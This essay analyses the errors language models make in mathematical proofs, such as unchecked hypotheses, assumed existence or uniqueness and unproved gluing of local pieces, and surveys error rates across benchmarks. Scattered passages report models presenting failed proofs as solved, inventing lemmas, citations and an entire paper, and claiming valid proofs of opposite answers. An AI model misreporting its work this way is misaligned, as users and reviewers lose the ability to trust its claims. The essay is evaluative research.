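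In their analysis of failed proofs by two newer models, GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, Kong and colleagues mention a proof that asserted uniform convergence of a series solution without establishing the required "compatibility conditions". For heat flow in a rod whose ends stay at temperature 0, for example, one such condition is that the initial temperature is also 0 at the ends. The usual solution is a sum of sine waves that are all 0 at the ends. If the rod starts at temperature 1 throughout, any finite number of these waves still adds up to almost 0 close enough to an end. The error there stays near 1 however many waves the sum includes, so the convergence at the starting time is not uniform.

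A reader can sometimes show that a theorem's condition fails without learning whether the conclusion is false. *UQ* (2025), a paper that tests language models on unsolved questions, includes a review of a proof that a certain quantity varies continuously. The proof establishes this for functions that are 0 outside a bounded region. To extend the result to every bounded continuous function f, it multiplies f by cut-off functions that are 0 far away, and relies on the claim that the products converge uniformly to f. This claim is false for the constant function f = 1 on the real line, because each product is 0 far from the origin and so differs from f by 1 there. The reviewer accepted the result for the smaller class of functions and called the general result unproved.

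The most recent case, from August 2026, is still unsettled. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which bounds the volume of certain convex bodies. Sienicki and Sienicki examined two reviews of the proof. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major revisions because the proof gave too little detail to check the hypotheses behind some positivity arguments and several steps that take a limit, including approximations that must hold uniformly. This reviewer had no counterexample, and Sienicki and Sienicki classify the proof as incompletely verified. The model also wrote Lean proofs of the main results. If the Lean statement matches the published theorem, the remaining doubt is about the written argument, not whether the theorem is true.

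### A formula for a different integral

A model can also apply a formula that is correct for one kind of object to another kind. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found this in one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to Question 2 of First Proof, where a single function W must keep Nelson's integral finite and nonzero in every case.

The integral runs over invertible square matrices g. The standard theory, by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika, covers the integral of W times V times a power of the determinant of g. Nelson's version, printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, multiplies W's matrix by u_Q, an identity matrix with one extra entry Q, before evaluating W. This change, called the *twist*, multiplies the integrand by a complex number of absolute value 1 that depends on Q and on the bottom-right entry of g. The integrand's absolute value stays the same everywhere, but the integral can change from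 zero to nonzero.

This matters because W is chosen before the question fixes the family that V comes from, and Q depends on how finely the functions in that family vary.

A simpler integral behaves similarly. Replace W with a step function on the interval from 0 to 1 that has N steps of equal width, and V with the wave cos(2πqx), where the positive whole number q is chosen after the step function. If q = N, the wave completes one full period on each step, so its positive and negative parts cancel and the integral of the product is 0. No step function therefore gives a nonzero integral for every q. If the integrand has a second factor of cos(2πqx), the constant function 1 does, because the integral of cos²(2πqx) from 0 to 1 is 1/2 for every q.

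Nelson's question has the same structure. The answer is yes, but without the twist it would be no, because any fixed W has limited detail, and some families vary so finely that the integral is 0 for every V in them. Corneli's AI agents began from the same standard theory, but they noted in their draft that the question modifies the integral, and they answered yes because the twist compensates for the fineness of the family. Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly answered no, using the untwisted formula as if the twist had no effect. The theorem it relied on is real, but the theorem's condition did not hold.

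The same model misused the binomial formula in one of its answers to Question 1, this time without naming a theorem. It expanded powers of the shifted field u + ψ as in (u + ψ)² = u² + 2uψ + ψ². The fields in that question are so rough that their ordinary powers are infinite, so mathematicians use corrected powers instead. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee point out that for the Φ⁴₃ measure, shifting the field also changes the corrections, so the formula fails without further terms.

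## Compactness, uniqueness and compatibility taken for granted

When a proof moves a limit inside an integral, the reader can see that the step needs a theorem. That need is easier to miss in a phrase such as "let u be the minimizer", which assumes that some function attains the minimum and that only one does. Both assumptions may need a proof.

The mathematician Oskar Perron made fun of the habit with a proof that 1 is the largest whole number:

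1. Let N be the largest positive whole number.
2. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be greater than N, so N would not be the largest.
3. Therefore N = 1.

Lines 2 and 3 are sound, but they show only that *if* there is a largest whole number, it is 1. The error is in line 1, which looks like a choice of notation.

### What compactness provides

Many existence proofs rely on compactness. A set is *compact* if every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. A continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains a minimum. The proof starts with a sequence of points at which the function's values approach their *infimum*, the greatest number that none of the values falls below. Some subsequence of these points converges to a point p in the set, and by continuity the value at p is the infimum.

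In ordinary n-dimensional space, a set is compact exactly when it is bounded and contains the limits of its convergent sequences. In infinitely many dimensions, a set can meet both conditions without being compact. Consider infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum, with distances given by Pythagoras's theorem. Let eₙ be the list with 1 in place n and 0 elsewhere. Every eₙ has length 1, and any two are √(1² + 1²) = √2 apart. The terms of a convergent sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, so no subsequence of e₁, e₂, e₃, … converges.

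A continuous function on the unit vectors of this space may therefore have no minimum. One example is f(x) = x₁² + x₂²/2 + x₃²/3 + …, which equals 1/n at eₙ. Its infimum is 0, but f(x) = 0 only at x = 0, which is not a unit vector.

Problems about the best curve or the best function are infinite-dimensional, because no finite list of numbers describes every curve. Karl Weierstrass published a famous example in 1870. Among smooth functions u on the interval from −1 to 1 with u(−1) = −1 and u(1) = 1, minimize the integral of x²u′(x)². The factor x² makes a steep slope cheap near x = 0, so it pays to climb there. For a small positive number ε, let

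u(x) = arctan(x/ε) / arctan(1/ε).

This function has the right values at both ends, and its slope is ε/(ε² + x²) divided by arctan(1/ε). Since x² is less than ε² + x², the integrand is at most ε²/(ε² + x²) divided by arctan(1/ε)². The integral is therefore at most 2ε/arctan(1/ε), which is about 0.013 for ε = 0.01 and tends to 0 with ε, so the infimum is 0. But a function that attained it would have slope 0 at every x except possibly 0, so it would be constant and could not go from −1 to 1.

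A model can also assume compactness indirectly. Kong and colleagues give an example of a proof that assumed a subspace F was finite-dimensional, although the problem did not say so. In a finite-dimensional subspace, every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence, and every point outside F has a nearest point in F. Neither is guaranteed if F is infinite-dimensional. For example, if F consists of the lists with only finitely many nonzero entries, the list (1, 1/2, 1/4, …) has no nearest point in F, because cutting it off later and later gives points of F that are arbitrarily close to it.

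### The circle as the shortest curve

Kong and colleagues print a model-written proof that makes the same mistake as Perron's joke. The model had to formulate a variational problem (minimizing a quantity over curves or functions) and use it to show that the circle has the smallest perimeter among smooth closed curves that don't cross themselves and enclose a fixed area A.

The model wrote the perimeter as an integral and looked for *stationary* curves, whose perimeter does not change to first order under small deformations that keep the area fixed. It showed that a stationary curve has constant curvature and is therefore a circle. It then argued that a minimizer must be stationary, and hence a circle, and that since a circle of area A exists, that circle attains the minimum.

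The expert marked this last step as a fatal error. Stationarity is necessary for a minimum, but the proof treated it as sufficient without first showing that some curve attains the minimum. The model proved only that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle.

The gap matters because the same calculation would also "prove" that the circle has the largest perimeter for its area, since a curve of largest perimeter would have to be stationary too. In fact, there is no largest perimeter. A rectangle of area 1 with sides 100 and 1/100 has a perimeter of just over 200, compared with about 3.5 for the circle, and longer rectangles have perimeters as large as one likes. Rounding the corners slightly makes these curves smooth.

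The expert also found a sign error four steps earlier, where the model defined the normal vector as pointing to the right of the curve but used the curvature formula for the one pointing to the left. This error changes the sign of the curvature, but the curvature is still constant, and the expert marked the error as recoverable.

A shortest curve does exist, so the model's conclusion is true. A few lines of estimates were enough to fill the gap in the earlier example of the equation cos x = sx, but here the missing part is much of the theorem. A proof by compactness could take curves whose perimeters approach the infimum, move them all into one disc and extract a convergent subsequence. However, the limit might have corners or touch itself, and then it would not be one of the curves the problem allows, so the proof needs a further argument.

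Adolf Hurwitz found a way to avoid the existence question by proving L² ≥ 4πA for every curve of length L and area A. Scale the curve so that L = 2π, let s be the distance travelled counterclockwise along it, and write its points as complex numbers in a Fourier series, z(s) = Σ cₖe^(iks), where k runs over all whole numbers. Moving at speed 1 means that Σ k²|cₖ|² = 1, and the area is A = π Σ k|cₖ|². Subtracting gives

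π − A = π Σ (k² − k)|cₖ|².

Since k² ≥ k for every integer k, no term on the right is negative, so A ≤ π, which is the inequality for L = 2π. The two sides are equal only if cₖ = 0 for every k except 0 and 1, and then the curve is a circle. This argument does not need a minimizer to exist, but it replaces the model's proof rather than repairing it, which supports the expert's mark.

The model's answer is partly defensible, because the problem asks for a variational formulation and a lecturer who only wanted the calculation might have accepted it. There is also a similar gap in a famous nineteenth-century argument by Jakob Steiner, who showed how to improve any curve other than a circle but took for granted that a best curve exists.

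### Compact manifolds with non-compact covers

Attempts at First Proof's Question 7, from Shmuel Weinberger, also left out a compactness condition. The question concerns a compact *manifold*, a space that looks like ordinary space near every point, and its *universal cover*, the space obtained by unrolling all its loops. For example, unrolling a circle gives a line. Rational homology is a way of counting holes. Weinberger asked whether the universal cover can have the same rational homology as a single point when the loops form a certain kind of group that contains an element of order 2, and the answer is no.

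The element of order 2 acts on the universal cover as a symmetry that moves every point. This would contradict the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem if the universal cover were compact, but here it is not, just as the line is not compact although the circle it covers is. By the theorem, a continuous map from a compact, reasonably well-behaved space to itself fixes some point if a number assigned to the map, its Lefschetz number, is not 0. For a space with the same rational homology as a point, that number is always 1.

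Abouzaid and colleagues tested models on the question with one prompt that discouraged web search and one that did not. Weinberger found the same false theorem in both resulting proofs. His counterexample is a translation of the line. A translation has no fixed point, but its Lefschetz number, as the proofs define it, is −1.

Other attempts used the *Euler characteristic*, which for a space built from finitely many cells is the number of vertices, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, and so on. A symmetry of order 2 that moves every point of such a space pairs off the cells, so the Euler characteristic is even. With infinitely many cells this sum is undefined, and the Euler characteristic has to be defined using homology instead. Weinberger describes an infinite complex that has such a symmetry and an Euler characteristic of 1.

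Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report the same error from one of two versions of Aletheia, a mathematics agent built at Google DeepMind. Two arguments in that version's proof depended on the Euler characteristic being even, without the finiteness assumptions that would justify this. Three experts accepted the other version's proof.

Weinberger also objects that the proofs in the First Proof tests use only two properties of the manifold. A construction by Fowler gives spaces that have both properties and a group of the forbidden kind, so no proof can work from those two properties alone, and adding detail could not have fixed these.

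### Two solutions to one equation

The isoperimetric proof showed that there is at most one candidate but not that one exists. The opposite mistake is to find a solution and assume it is the only one.

The differential equation y′ = 2√|y| with y(0) = 0 has infinitely many solutions for t ≥ 0. The constant function y = 0 is one. Another is y = t², because its slope is 2t and 2√(t²) is also 2t. A solution can also stay at 0 until any time c and then follow (t − c)². With time reversed, and up to constants, the equation describes the water level in a leaking bucket, and someone who finds the bucket empty can't work out when it ran dry.

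The missing hypothesis is a *Lipschitz condition*. A function f satisfies this condition near the starting value if there is a constant C with |f(y) − f(z)| ≤ C|y − z| for all y and z near that value. The equation y′ = f(y) then has exactly one solution with that starting value, at least for a short time.

To prove uniqueness, suppose that y and z are two solutions with the same starting value, and let M be the largest distance between them up to time h. The distance between them grows no faster than |f(y) − f(z)|, which is at most C|y − z|, and so at most CM. Therefore M ≤ ChM, and if h is less than 1/C, M must be 0. The function 2√|y| has no such constant C near 0, because 2√y / y = 2/√y grows without bound as y approaches 0.

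Continuity of f alone guarantees that a solution exists. The usual proof, due to Giuseppe Peano, constructs approximate solutions and uses compactness to extract a convergent subsequence. Different subsequences may converge to different solutions, so compactness does not give uniqueness.

Proofs often establish a formula by checking that both sides satisfy the same differential equation with the same starting value, then concluding by uniqueness that they are equal. This works when the Lipschitz condition holds, but applied to the equation above, it would give the false result t² = 0.

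Something similar happens in probability. The nth *moment* of a random variable X is the expected value of Xⁿ. A proof may calculate all the moments of X, show that they match those of a known distribution and conclude that X has that distribution. This inference is valid if X is bounded, or more generally if the probability that |X| exceeds t falls at least exponentially fast as t grows, but it can fail otherwise.

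The standard counterexample is the *lognormal* distribution, which is the distribution of e^Z when Z follows the standard bell curve. Its nth moment is e^(n²/2), which is already above 10²¹ for n = 10. Multiply the lognormal density at each x > 0 by 1 + sin(2π ln x). The result is never negative, and it has exactly the same moments:

1. Write z = ln x. The change in the nth moment is the integral of e^(nz) sin(2πz) against the standard bell curve.
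2. Multiplying the bell curve by e^(nz) moves its centre from 0 to n and multiplies its height by e^(n²/2).
3. The moved curve is symmetric about n, while sin(2πz) takes opposite values at equal distances on either side of any whole number. The positive and negative parts cancel, so the integral is 0.

The case n = 0 shows that the total probability is still 1. But the distributions are different. At x = e^(3/4), about 2.12, the new density is 0 and the lognormal density is about 0.14.

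Documented model errors of this kind are scarce. Kong and colleagues give examples of their ten error types, but none is an assumption of uniqueness. Abouzaid and colleagues mention no such assumption in their comments on the first ten First Proof questions. Markers may well have seen such errors and classified them more broadly, for example as unjustified logical leaps.

### Local pieces that may not fit together

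A proof can construct an object near every point of a space and still fail to construct it on the whole space. Angles on a circle are an example. Three overlapping arcs cover the circle, from −10° to 130°, from 110° to 250° and from 230° to 370°. On each arc, the angle is a continuous function of the point. These functions agree on the overlaps near 120° and 240°, but near 0° the first function is close to 0° and the third is close to 360°. Adding 360° to the first function removes this mismatch but creates one near 120°. No choice of multiples of 360° to add makes the functions agree on all three overlaps, because the angle changes by 360° over one trip around the circle.

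In First Proof's Question 8, the local pieces can be made to fit together, but doing so takes work. The question, from Mohammed Abouzaid, concerns surfaces made of flat polygons in four-dimensional space. That space can be treated as a pair of planes, so that every shape in it casts a shadow on each plane. A flat face is *Lagrangian* if, for every parallelogram in it, the signed areas of the two shadows add up to 0. Abouzaid asked whether a surface with Lagrangian faces, exactly four of which meet at every vertex, always has a *Lagrangian smoothing*, and the answer is yes. A Lagrangian smoothing is a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that approaches the original surface and whose members are related by motions of space that preserve the area rule (Hamiltonian isotopies).

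In one easy example, each plane contains one polygon, and the surface consists of all pairs of a point on the first polygon and a point on the second. This surface is a torus with a flat face for each pairing of a side of one polygon with a side of the other. The shadow of any parallelogram in a face is a line segment on each plane, so both areas are 0. Four faces meet at each vertex because two sides meet at each corner of each polygon. Rounding the corners of both polygons without changing the areas they enclose gives a smoothing.

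Abouzaid proves that the surface looks like a vertex of this torus near any vertex where it is not flat, after a linear change of coordinates that preserves the area rule. It can therefore be smoothed there by rounding two corners. But the change of coordinates depends on the vertex, so rounding in the coordinates of one end of an edge usually produces a different strip along the edge from rounding in the coordinates of the other end. Somewhere along the edge, one strip has to turn into the other while staying Lagrangian.

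The best two solutions in the tests by Abouzaid and colleagues proved the statement about vertices correctly, with essentially the same linear algebra as the human proof. Both then moved each vertex and each edge into a standard position without discussing whether these choices were compatible. Abouzaid writes that this omission made it clear in advance that there had to be a gap, though in one case he found it only after a careful reading. There, the model chose neighbourhoods of the edges disjoint from those of the vertices, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. In the other proof, smoothing the vertices changed the surface near the edges, so the model's method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

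Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use this question as their main example of a "local-to-global compatibility gap". They describe the local steps as correct and the global argument as absent. According to Abouzaid, however, both proofs contained a global argument, with a specific error in each. He thinks both errors can be repaired, but only with long calculations of coordinate changes that would become extremely burdensome in any generalisation.

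His own proof is designed to avoid most of those calculations. It assigns a Lagrangian plane to every point of the surface. The planes have a fixed direction near each vertex and vary smoothly along the edges and faces. Near an edge, the permitted planes form a *contractible* space, one that can be shrunk to a point within itself, so a choice at one end can always be joined to a choice at the other. With these planes, functions on the surface describe its smoothings. Two such functions differ by a smooth function, so gradually blending them gives another smoothing, whereas blending two Lagrangian surfaces directly would usually break the area rule.

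### How other attempts at Question 8 fared

Feng and colleagues obtained a proof of the same statement from each version of Aletheia. They rated one inadequate, although three experts had passed it after a quick appraisal. Five of seven experts accepted the other proof. The remaining two considered it incomplete, and one reviewer called the extension of the vertex smoothings along the edges the "shakiest part". None of the seven identified an error, but they disagreed about whether the vague steps needed only minor revisions. The team that built Aletheia ran this evaluation, and some of the mathematicians it consulted were partly affiliated with Google, so the favourable majority is weaker evidence than an independent review would be. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five of an internal model's ten attempts as having a high chance of being correct, and Question 8 is not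 one of them.

In *Research Report*, Alfieri and Novak (2026) describe working on the question with ChatGPT 5.2 for about a week, starting from the edges instead of the vertices. ChatGPT's argument for smoothing an edge away from its ends looked correct at first, but the group checking it judged it to be nonsense, and the two mathematicians wrote their own. To close the holes left around the vertices, they still needed to show that each smoothed edge region meets a small sphere around the vertex in a suitable knot, and they list this among the remaining gaps.

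ChatGPT also made the reverse mistake and claimed an incompatibility that did not exist. It chose a function on each face so that the functions on neighbouring faces differed by a constant along their common edge, much as angle functions do on overlapping arcs of a circle. It then proposed that the sum of these constants around a vertex could prevent a smoothing. But all the faces contain the vertex, so each constant is the difference between two functions' values there. These differences cancel around a full circuit, so the sum is always 0. Alfieri and Novak report that ChatGPT returned to the idea repeatedly.

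Even a correct "yes" to this question is little evidence that the argument behind it is valid. In a side experiment, their colleague Gordana Matić asked Gemini Pro in one conversation to prove that the answer is yes and in another to prove that it is no. Both times, Gemini claimed that it could give a valid proof.

In the First Proof tests, the models worked out the linear algebra at the vertices but hurried through the gluing. An and colleagues reported this imbalance between easy and hard steps, and Abouzaid and colleagues call it a recurring theme in the referee reports on First Proof's second batch.

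Sometimes the pieces must be identical, not just compatible. In some attempts at Nelson's Question 2, the model constructed a different function W for each case instead of one for all of them. Nelson notes that this version of the problem is much easier and has a well-known solution. In some of these attempts, but not all, the model acknowledged that it had solved a weaker problem.

### The word "the"

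In such proofs, people and language models write "the minimizer", "the solution" or "the standard position" before showing that there is exactly one. Rewriting the sentence without "the" often reveals what is missing. The isoperimetric proof then ends with "if there is a shortest curve, it is a circle". In the differential equation example, "t² is a solution and 0 is a solution" doesn't suggest that the two are equal. When each end of an edge has *a* standard position, the reader can ask whether the two ends have the same one.

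## How often these errors occur

The faulty proofs described so far are ones that somebody chose to write about, so they don't show how common the two faults are. Several research groups have counted failed proofs on fixed sets of problems, and some have also sorted the failures by type. None uses "invented lemma" or "dropped hypothesis" as a category, but their categories overlap with the two faults, so the counts give a range at best.

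### Competition and school problems in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition with six proof problems. Each model tried every problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions. Four judges marked the solutions out of 7 points, with two judges for each problem. All four were former members of a national olympiad team or finalists in the selection for one.

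The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points out of 42, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. These models are now out of date. According to figures Kong and colleagues take from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), newer models score much higher on the olympiad than on the team's own university-level problems.

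For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained. They classified it as "logic" (fallacies and unjustified leaps), "assumption" (unproven or incorrect assumptions), "creativity" (a hopeless approach) or "algebra/arithmetic" (miscalculations). Logic errors were the most common. An invented lemma could count as either a logic error or an assumption, so these categories don't show how many lemmas were invented. The judges also noticed that models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, often treated critical steps as trivial.

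Petrov and colleagues also note that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models' answers almost always presented the problem as solved. The exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger collection by some of the same researchers, contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges marked 43% of the proofs as correct and the rest as incorrect.

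A proof failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, or if it cited a theorem that the judge could not quickly find online. These rules come close to describing invented lemmas. A proof with a dropped hypothesis could still pass if the condition was easy to check, because a proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 points out of 7. The judges wrote a short justification for each verdict but did not assign an error type, so the corpus's 57% failure rate is not broken down by type of error.

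To see how reliable the verdicts were, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark about a tenth of the proofs. The judges agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that one judge overlooks is probably hard for the other to see too. When both miss it, they agree, and the calculation treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. The true error rate could therefore be higher than 5%, especially for faults that are easy to read past.

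Models also sometimes reached a correct answer without a valid proof. On problems with a numerical answer, also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

In more than 15 solutions in the corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem, G8 from the 2004 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of these solutions had nothing to do with geometry, including one about contestants queueing outside a restaurant. The citation always came where the model seemed stuck, and none of the other models did this. The pattern resembles the "Quoted Theorem" from First Proof's second batch.

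Guo and colleagues were the first of these groups to use a category that nearly matches one of the two faults. Their *RFMDataset* has 200 proof problems, 52 at junior high school, 88 at senior high school and 60 at undergraduate level. Ten models tried each problem once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs. It accepted between 14% and 59.5% of the proofs, depending on the model, and rejected 1,418 of the 2,000 overall.

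Gemini could give a failed proof any number of the ten error labels, so adding the shares of the labels would count some proofs more than once. Four labels were the most common for every model: "Logic Violation", "Hidden Assumption", "Vague Argument" and "Incomplete Proof". Dropped hypotheses fall under "Hidden Assumption" and some invented lemmas under "Vague Argument", so both faults were probably common. On harder problems, the share of vague arguments rose and the share of hidden assumptions fell slightly.

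On 240 answers, Gemini's verdicts had a correlation of 0.88 with those of human markers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. But that comparison covered only whether each proof was correct, so it did not test the labels for why proofs failed. Gemini's strictness about unfamiliar theorems would also inflate the number of "Incomplete Proof" labels.

The failure rate also depended heavily on which model judged the proofs. Gemini rejected 126 of the 200 proofs by the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 87 of the same proofs, and a third model, Doubao-1.6-thinking-pro, rejected only 69. The models' ranking stayed much the same under each judge, so the study is better evidence of how the models compare than of how often they failed.

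The prompt in the main test contained only the problem, so the models may have left some arguments vague even though they could have given the details if asked. Guo and colleagues checked this by telling three models to make every step rigorous and to prove any nontrivial theorem they used. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 28% for Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, but fell from 21% to 20.5% for o4-mini and from 37% to 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1. With 200 problems, changes of this size could be due to chance. The results give little reason to think that the models left out justifications only because the prompt hadn't asked for them.

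### University-level proofs in 2026

The most detailed recent count comes from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong and colleagues, July 2026), which contains 200 proof problems at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5-xhigh, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, had the best result. It scored 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the qualifying-exam problems, where 100 would mean that every proof was accepted. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59 and 40.

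Kong and colleagues marked these proofs with a verifier they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations, rather than with human experts. They ran the verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. In a test on 94 other proofs, chosen partly because they were hard to judge, this procedure accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 85% of the invalid ones. The scores are therefore approximate, with errors in both directions.

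Kong and colleagues then sorted 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5-xhigh and 177 by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker open model, giving each failure one label. Four of the labels could cover an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis:

| Label | What it covers | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem Misapplication | Using a theorem without checking its conditions, or when they fail | 2 | 1 |
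| Unjustified Assumption | Adding a condition that the problem does not give | 10 | 16 |
| Unjustified Logical Leap | Asserting a nontrivial intermediate claim without adequate proof | 13 | 41 |
| Mathematical Fact Error | Asserting a false intermediate claim | 8 | 18 |
| All failures | | 94 | 177 |

The two faults account for 2% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's failures if only "Theorem Misapplication" counts, 27% if unjustified assumptions and unjustified leaps also count, and 35% if false claims count as well. For the weaker model, the corresponding shares are 1%, 33% and 43%.

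The 2% figure is almost certainly too low, because the same mistake can get a different label depending on how the model words it. In the earlier example, a model applies the theorem that a finite-dimensional subspace has a nearest point to every point outside it, without checking that its subspace F is finite-dimensional. If the model writes "since F is finite-dimensional" when the problem does not say so, the label is "Unjustified Assumption". If it applies the theorem without mentioning the condition, the label is "Theorem Misapplication".

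The 35% figure may include other kinds of error. For example, a false formula counts as a fact error even if the model only misremembered it. An unjustified leap may be a faulty inference from correct statements, with no auxiliary claim involved.

But 35% isn't an upper limit either. The most common label for GPT-5.5-xhigh's failures was "Wrong Proof Intent", with 27 cases in which the model misjudged whether a statement was true or which direction it had to prove. A model that "disproves" a true statement must make a mistake somewhere, and that mistake could be an invented lemma. The error in the attempts at Hairer's question in First Proof was a false premise, but a marker who looked first at the answer could have filed them under this label. Another 13 failures are labelled "Other".

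Kong and colleagues do not report whether people or a model assigned the labels, or how often two markers agreed on a label. Experts annotated the separate set of 888 proofs used to test verifiers, but they may not have labeled these failures. With only 94 failures, moving five from one label to another would change each label's share by about 5 percentage points.

The shares also depend on whether they are calculated from all proofs or only from failed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh's scores correspond to an average of 71 failures on the 200 undergraduate problems and 23 on the 45 harder ones, or 94 in total. The failures that Kong and colleagues sorted therefore seem to come from one attempt at each problem, although each model made four. If so, the four labels in the table apply to 33 of 245 proofs by GPT-5.5-xhigh (13%) and 76 of 245 by the weaker model (31%). As shares of failed proofs, the figures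 are much closer, at 35% and 43%, because the stronger model fails less often. The shares of all proofs are useful for estimating the risk in the next proof, and the shares of failed proofs are useful for finding the error in a proof known to have failed.

The prompt discouraged both faults by telling models to explain each step, use only well-known theorems and state clearly when they did not know how to prove an intermediate result. The faults might be more common without these instructions.

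### Research questions

First Proof has no comparable table of errors, but the mathematicians who set its first ten questions in February 2026 also judged the answers and explained what was wrong with them. According to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, the models failed on nearly all ten.

By a rough count from the explanations, at least four of the ten questions had an attempt that relied on an auxiliary result that was false, nonexistent or missing a condition. Three have already come up: the false equivalence in Question 1, the "standard" existence result in Question 2 and the fixed-point theorem without compactness in Question 7. The fourth is Question 5, Andrew Blumberg's question on algebraic topology. In several attempts, models cited nonexistent lemmas that they attributed to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and in at least one the model appears to have made up an entire paper. Question 8 would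 be a fifth if the unproved compatibility of local pieces counts as an invented lemma.

Some of the other failures were different. On Question 3, from Lauren Williams, a model built a random process from the probabilities that the process was supposed to produce, an approach the question had ruled out as trivial. In other attempts, it replaced the polynomials in the question with a related family. On Question 6, from Daniel Spielman, the model stated a correct bound but only vaguely sketched a proof.

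The figure of four out of ten can't be compared with Kong and colleagues' percentages, because it is a count of questions rather than proofs, and the models made several attempts at some questions. The mathematicians also chose to describe the errors they found worth explaining.

In the second batch, in June 2026, the referees objected to unproved or false auxiliary claims in proofs for at least four problems, those about matroids, von Neumann algebras, weighted coins and Guth's geometry result. A count of only the proofs that the referees recommended rejecting would miss the one about von Neumann algebras, for which the referees recommended major revisions.

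### An audit of eight proofs

To check directly for unproved claims, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer Questions 1, 2 and 5 from the first batch three times each. One run failed because of a usage limit, leaving eight proofs, none of them correct. One reader checked all eight and found that each depended on at least one unproved claim.

These claims divide fairly evenly between the two faults. In four proofs, the model introduced the claim with a phrase such as "fundamental result", "standard result" or "follows directly from the definition", which makes it an invented lemma. In three others, it used real results where their conditions did not hold or nobody had shown that they did. The remaining proof is the one that misused the binomial formula.

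Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tested two automatic checks. One extracted the citations and searched for them in an online archive of preprints. It found matches for 16 of the 22 citations and was inconclusive for the other six. The audit did not confirm that any citation was fabricated, but a shared surname was enough to count as a match, and one citation in number theory matched a paper on gravitational waves.

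The other check scanned the proofs for phrases like "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument" and passed each matching sentence to a language model, which judged whether it made a nontrivial claim that the proof depended on, without proof or citation. The scan found six sentences. The model confirmed five as unproved claims, and a software error prevented a verdict on the sixth. The reader judged all five to be real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The scan missed the other four proofs because the model that wrote them had not used any of the listed phrases for their main fault.

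Eight out of eight is weak evidence about how common the faults are. Even if the eight proofs were an independent random sample, a true rate of 69% would produce that result about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). They were not a random sample. They answer just three questions, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose because the mathematicians' comments already described made-up citations or unproved premises there. All eight attempts also failed, and a proof that reaches a false conclusion must contain a bad step. The audit does show that the bad steps in these proofs included claims that a citation check would not flag.

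The models in the original First Proof tests did make up citations, but they were also stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that a larger model may try to cite a specific named result and invent one when nothing fits, while a smaller model uses general phrases instead. They add that their choice of questions could equally explain the difference, and that eight proofs are too few to tell.

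### OpenAI's manuscripts

The largest recent collection of research proofs comes from OpenAI, which published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. It has withdrawn three of them over a sign error and revised fourteen, in some cases to clarify hypotheses. In total, it has withdrawn or revised 17 manuscripts (2.4%).

The 2.4% figure is far below the failure rates in the other studies, but it includes only problems that somebody noticed and OpenAI acted on, whereas Kong and colleagues' verifier checked every proof in their study. The figure can easily grow, because refereeing hundreds of research manuscripts takes a long time.

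A sign error is neither an invented lemma nor a dropped hypothesis. A revision that clarifies a hypothesis corrects an error if the theorem was false without the added condition, but only makes the manuscript easier to read if the condition was already clear from the context.

About 42% of the main results have been formalized, so those results hold if the formal statements match the ones in the manuscripts. The other 58% depend on the written arguments.

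### Why the rates are hard to compare

Much of the variation in failure rates comes from the choice of problems. Dekoninck and colleagues aimed to fill their corpus with problems that models would solve about half the time. When the models solved about 65% of the national competition problems, the team added more from international competitions. The overall success rate of 43% therefore partly reflects that target. The best model's proofs were correct 92% of the time on problems from the Irish olympiad and 18% of the time on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

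Kong and colleagues also removed problems for which models kept producing proofs that their verifier judged correct. This makes the remaining problems better for comparing strong models, but it raises the failure rate. A student who asks for the proof of a standard textbook theorem will probably see fewer errors than these studies suggest.

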